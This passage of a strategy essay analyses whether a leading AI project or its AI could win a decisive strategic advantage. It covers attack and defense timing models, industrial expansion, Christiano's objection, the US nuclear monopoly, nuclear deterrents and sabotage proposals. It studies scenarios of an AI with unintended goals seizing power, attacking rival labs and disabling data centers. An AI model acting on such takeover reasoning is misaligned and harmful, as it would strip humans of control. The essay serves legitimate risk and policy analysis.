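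Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defenses, because research on hacking suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a program has 100 unknown flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1 percent chance of repairing the flaw the attacker found. A defender with the resources to find and repair nearly all the flaws may gain the advantage.

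### What becomes of Bostrom's comparison

T drops out only under assumptions that Bostrom doesn't share. Under those assumptions, he seems to have compared the wrong two numbers.

The model gives both projects the same takeoff time. If the runner-up's takeoff is shorter, perhaps because it can copy the leader's methods, it finishes closer behind the leader than it started, and the leader has only that shorter lead. In the earlier example of theft, a thief with as much computing power as the leader finished two weeks after it, and one with a tenth as much finished eighteen and a half months after it. An attack that takes three months would beat the second thief but not the first, unless the first needed more than two and a half months to set up a defense.

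The model also treats a half-developed AI as helpless. Suppose instead that the runner-up's system can start building a defense h months before its takeoff is over, while the leader still has to finish before it can attack. The condition becomes

A < L + D − h

The runner-up cannot start its defense before its takeoff begins, so h is at most T. Suppose the lag is six months, an attack takes three months and a defense takes one. If takeoff lasts a year and the runner-up can start defending itself five months before its own takeoff ends, its defense is complete two months after the leader finishes, which is too soon for a three-month attack to succeed. If takeoff lasts two weeks, h is at most two weeks, so the leader has at least six and a half months to attack. A takeoff shorter than the lag therefore helps the leader, because no half-developed rival AI exists when it finishes. This advantage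 would shrink if the leader could also attack before finishing, and it would vanish if attacking and defending required equal capability.

Bostrom also disagrees directly with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein about whether the shape of the takeoff matters. He thinks a leader whose takeoff ends with a fast phase gains a great advantage. They say the shape makes no difference, because in their model a finished defense works against an attacker of any ability. Bostrom has the better case here, because it is hard to believe that a defense would stop an attacker forty times as capable as the defender, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape would matter if relative capability affected who won.

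### More rivals, and doubt about who leads

With several rivals, the leader has to satisfy A < L + D for each one. It must also divide its resources among the attacks, which slows each one. Suppose four rivals are 2, 3, 6 and 7 months behind, a defense takes half a month, and attacking all four takes three months. The leader would be too late to stop the nearest rival, whose defense would be ready after two and a half months, and that failure alone would leave the world with two powers.

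More rivals also mean more possible attackers, so each AI has more reason to spend its time on defense. Uncertainty about who is ahead is another reason, because an AI that might be behind is less likely to succeed if it attacks, and it risks being caught without a defense while it prepares. Being caught is worse than failing in an attack, since a failed attack leaves two powers in the world, while an AI without a defense loses everything.

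This uncertainty is realistic. In the spring of 2026, release dates did not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic had the more capable internal system, and each lab presumably knew little more about the other. A leader that finished a takeoff in a few weeks might be fairly sure it was first, because another project would have had to start within the same few weeks to be level with it. The leader could be much less sure after a two-year takeoff.

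The model leaves out bargaining. Wars are destructive, so two rational opponents would normally both gain by settling. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect settlements between AIs to fail, because each side would hide its real strength and the leader would still gain by attacking after the runner-up made concessions. If the AIs could make promises they couldn't break, or had much to gain from trading with each other, both would be more likely to survive.

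### From intelligence to physical power

How long an attack takes depends mostly on whether it can be done with software alone. A system already good at hacking might disable a rival lab's computers within days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have this kind of attack in mind, and they say disempowering humanity would probably look much more like a conventional war. Their model therefore applies better to a rival lab than to a rival country.

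According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a project seeking a decisive strategic advantage would by default automate AI development first and then the development of other technologies. The second step, which would include the equipment needed for war, comes after the takeoff or at best overlaps with its end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports skeptics' objection that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. A superintelligence might design a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but someone would have to build the factory, make thousands of interceptors, test them and put them in place.

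The time this would take is probably the least certain number in the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of months could be decisive after a rapid intelligence explosion. But the reason he gives there is that months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. That is a claim about capability, and it leaves open how long the leader would need to build anything.

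The project that leads in AI may not also lead in industrial growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *industrial explosion* for a rapid expansion of physical production that follows an intelligence explosion. They think authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster than democracies by saving and reinvesting more of what they produce or by ignoring environmental rules. A country that obtained similar AI within a year of the leader could then overtake it while both were expanding their industry.

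A leader could avoid much of the delay by using physical power that already exists. In KatjaGrace's reading group, one participant gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that the conquests owed much to disease and that large numbers of local rebels had joined the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo later replied that an AI would have local help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice, with the AI somehow in charge at the end.

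This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence must build its own army, but the process could still be slow. A faction has to learn to trust its adviser, and a war between large countries usually takes months or years. The Spaniards' opponents also had no idea what was coming, whereas governments have been reading about AI takeovers for over a decade.

The leader might not need to conquer anyone. Another participant suggested that a dominant AI could let other systems exist if it capped their power, for example by controlling how much computing they could use. To prevent a rival superintelligence, it would have to disable or control a limited number of large data centers. That is a much smaller task than ruling the world, but most of those data centers are in countries with armed forces.

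### Christiano's 10,000-fold objection

Paul Christiano argued in the reading group that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or an alliance. A small group with a technical advantage still does less research than everyone else combined, so larger groups overtake it unless the advantage is enormous. Usually the small group sells or leases the technology before that happens, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

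One participant replied that this standard was too strict, because a project could gain control without producing more than half of the world's output. It might need to produce only enough to defeat the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal what others produced, or act like the Italian mafia, which runs legitimate businesses, controls part of the police and disrupts cooperation among the rest.

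Christiano answered that his figure already allowed for this. A 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest share of world output, and after a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. His arithmetic is right, since 10,000 times $1 billion is $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output in 2014. He also doubted that theft would favor the AI project, because AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought governments were more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than such a firm was to rob the world without serious consequences.

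Labs have become far larger since then, and the biggest now spend tens of billions of dollars a year. The table uses round figures of $80 billion for one of these labs, $120 trillion for world output, and $3 trillion for world military spending.

| What the project must match each year | Gain needed with a $1 billion budget | Gain needed with an $80 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| World military spending ($3 trillion) | 3,000-fold | 38-fold |
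| An eighth of world output ($15 trillion) | 15,000-fold | 190-fold |
| All of present world output ($120 trillion) | 120,000-fold | 1,500-fold |

The objection that a 190-fold gain is implausibly large is now much weaker. In the timetable by Chan and colleagues, AI software becomes about 500 times as good within 17 months of full automation.

It is stronger as a claim about time. A 190-fold increase takes about seven and a half doublings, so a lab with a two-month lead would have to double its output every eight days. Software might improve that fast near the end of a takeoff, but factories, power stations and weapons almost certainly could not. Drone production, for example, would not rise 500-fold just because an AI did 500 times as much research. With a four-year lead, the lab would have more than six months for each doubling, which is at least imaginable.

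A larger lab is also harder to overlook. Christiano granted that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he did not expect the world to stay that unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. A firm that spends $80 billion a year relies on chip suppliers, power companies and a government that could send in the police, so its own government may be its first rival. Bostrom, too, expected governments to monitor the leading projects or take them over if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. If a government took over the leading project, there could still be a single winner, but it would be a state.

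Christiano thought a small group could gain a decisive advantage if the importance of different resources changed abruptly. If AI research suddenly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources by value might then have 90 percent. The change would have to surprise people, since otherwise they would bid up the price of the newly important resources in advance. Investors have since bid up these prices considerably, so part of this revaluation has already happened in public.

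KatjaGrace added that a very capable AI gives no one a strategic advantage if many parties control copies of it. A lab that sells its best system to everyone may transform the economy without being able to control it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The best historical test of the last premise is the period after Hiroshima. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb until August 1949. It had a lead of 49 months over the Soviet Union but did not use that lead to prevent a rival.

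Bostrom thinks the United States might have been able to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear program, carrying out the threat if necessary. Or it could have used its few bombs as a bargaining chip to set up a world authority with a nuclear monopoly of its own. People proposed both at the time. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favored threatening or launching a first strike. In 1946 the American government proposed a version of the milder idea, the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international body. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected other countries to outvote it at the United Nations.

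Whether force would have worked is less clear. In KatjaGrace's discussion, one reader thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost a large part of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941 and 1942 and had recovered. Airplanes would have had to carry the bombs through good air defenses, and Stalin might have responded by occupying the rest of Europe. A third reader added that the Americans would have found it very hard to stay dominant.

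In the terms of the Lag-Attack-Defense model, L was 49 months, but A may have been longer, and the Soviet Union's large army was a partial defense. A rival can be dangerous without the leader's technology. The case is therefore evidence against inferring from a long lead alone that the leader will have no rival. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which could presumably do more in four years than the United States could with a handful of bombs.

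It is also a case of restraint, and Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might show less of it than a government. People's appetite for resources is limited, so a government in a comfortable position will not risk it to gain the rest of the world. An AI might value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. People tend to stop at a result that is good enough, or follow rules against aggression, while an AI might choose whatever action it rates highest. Expected losses, uncertainty and the fear of disloyal allies would also restrain an AI less, since it might win with few losses and its copies could share its goals.

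A small calculation shows how much the first of these reasons can matter. Let total victory be worth 1 to the leader, total defeat 0, and leaving the rival alone v. If an attack ends in either victory or defeat, a leader that maximizes its expected payoff should attack only if its chance of victory is greater than v. For a prosperous government, v might be 0.95, so it should not attack even at odds of ten to one in its favor. For an AI that controlled a thousandth of the resources it could hope to win, and valued resources in strict proportion to their quantity, v would be 0.001, so it would attack even with a 1 percent chance of victory.

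The comparison depends on the AI's goals. An AI that cared only about a limited task, or accepted firm rules against seizing power, could be more restrained than any government. If people remain in control of the system, their caution and scruples still apply, although a takeover would look easier and safer to them than it did to President Truman. Bostrom's reasons are therefore strongest if the system pursues ends its makers did not intend, a case he also worries about.

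An AI willing to attack may still have reason to wait. If it was confident of staying ahead, it could hold off until victory was almost certain, but if it expected a rival within two months, it might have to attack while the odds were still poor. A short lead can therefore make conflict more likely while reducing the AI's chance of winning.

### Rivals with nuclear weapons

A rival lab has to finish its own takeoff before its AI can defend it. But China and Russia can already defend themselves by threatening to destroy the leader's cities, however far behind their AI projects are. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning the race would let a country dominate the losers completely.

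*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for a superintelligence to provide its first owner with a decisive military advantage. The owner's military capability would have to advance extremely fast, because other states could roughly keep up with gradual gains. The system would also have to destroy a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Bostrom's comparison of T with L is relevant to the first condition but hardly at all to the second.

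Rendall and colleagues describe two ways an AI might overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help build a missile defense that let nothing through. Aschenbrenner believes the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect the deterrents and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

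The required standard is very high. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. If an enemy launched 100 warheads and the defense had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, independently, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one got through. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, the defense would need about a 99.95 percent chance of stopping each one. The leader also could not rehearse against a real attack.

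Fearon's side looks stronger if the leader has only a few months to act, because hunting submarines across an ocean requires manufacturing and deploying sensors and weapons. That could easily change if the leader had ten years to build them. A purely digital attack on the systems that control adversaries' weapons would be faster, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think adversaries could probably harden those systems enough to keep a credible ability to strike back.

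Nuclear deterrence protects a country from conquest or destruction, but it does not give the country an equally good AI. It also may not stop the leading project from crippling foreign data centers, manipulating foreign politics or growing much richer. Few governments would start a nuclear war over an unexplained failure at a data center. A nuclear-armed state could therefore stay independent and still lose the ability to build a superintelligence. Whether it would still be an effective rival depends on whether the leading project wants to rule it or only to stay ahead.

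Rendall and colleagues warn that states worried about a disarming first strike might be quick to use their weapons in a crisis, even if the worry was unfounded.

### Sabotage before the takeoff ends

States that expect to lose their deterrent have a reason to act before the leader finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build on this to propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under this proposal, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an irreversible advantage.

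The length of the takeoff matters a great deal here. If a rival state needs W months from the start of the takeoff to notice it, decide what to do and cripple the project, sabotage during the takeoff can work only if

W < T

This condition doesn't depend on how far behind the runner-up is. A country ten years behind in AI could still damage a data center. Intelligence agencies and governments would have a fair chance to react to a takeoff of 17 months, but almost none to react to one of two weeks. A very fast takeoff would therefore protect the leader from other states as well as from other labs, so Bostrom's argument is strongest in the case where he made it most confidently.

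Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress comes in small steps, and no single step is obviously the one to attack. A state might not know how far a rival had got or who had sabotaged its own project. The damage might not last either, since a lab can rebuild a data center or move its training elsewhere. The attacker would also risk nuclear retaliation, since the United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could reasonably choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

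A reply posted under their article, written as if by one of the proposal's authors, proposes a red line. States could treat it as a hostile act if a project set thousands of AIs to fully automated AI research. According to the reply, this process would probably take months, and rivals could detect and disrupt it. This is plausible if current estimates of takeoff length are about right, but it assumes a slow enough takeoff without showing that there will be one. It also depends on good intelligence about rival projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that such projects are harder for rivals to observe than the proposal assumes. The red line is already blurred, since by August 2026 AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

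A state could avoid the time limit by striking before the takeoff starts. The data centers are large and slow to build, and many are in known locations. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country racing toward superintelligence runs a serious risk of war unless its rivals don't understand the stakes, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they can still win. They consider secrecy unlikely to work at the necessary scale. But the earlier the strike, the weaker the evidence that it is necessary. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most of the world regards training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as an outrage.

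Sabotage is harder to use because today's race is close. If China delayed the leading American lab by two months, another American lab would probably take the lead. A Chinese lab seven months behind could draw level only if its government delayed the leader by seven months, the second lab by about five, and every other lab ahead of it by some shorter period, without provoking a war.

Theft might be safer than destruction. A second reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests counting the theft of a model's weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would work much better for a state with plenty of chips than for one without them.
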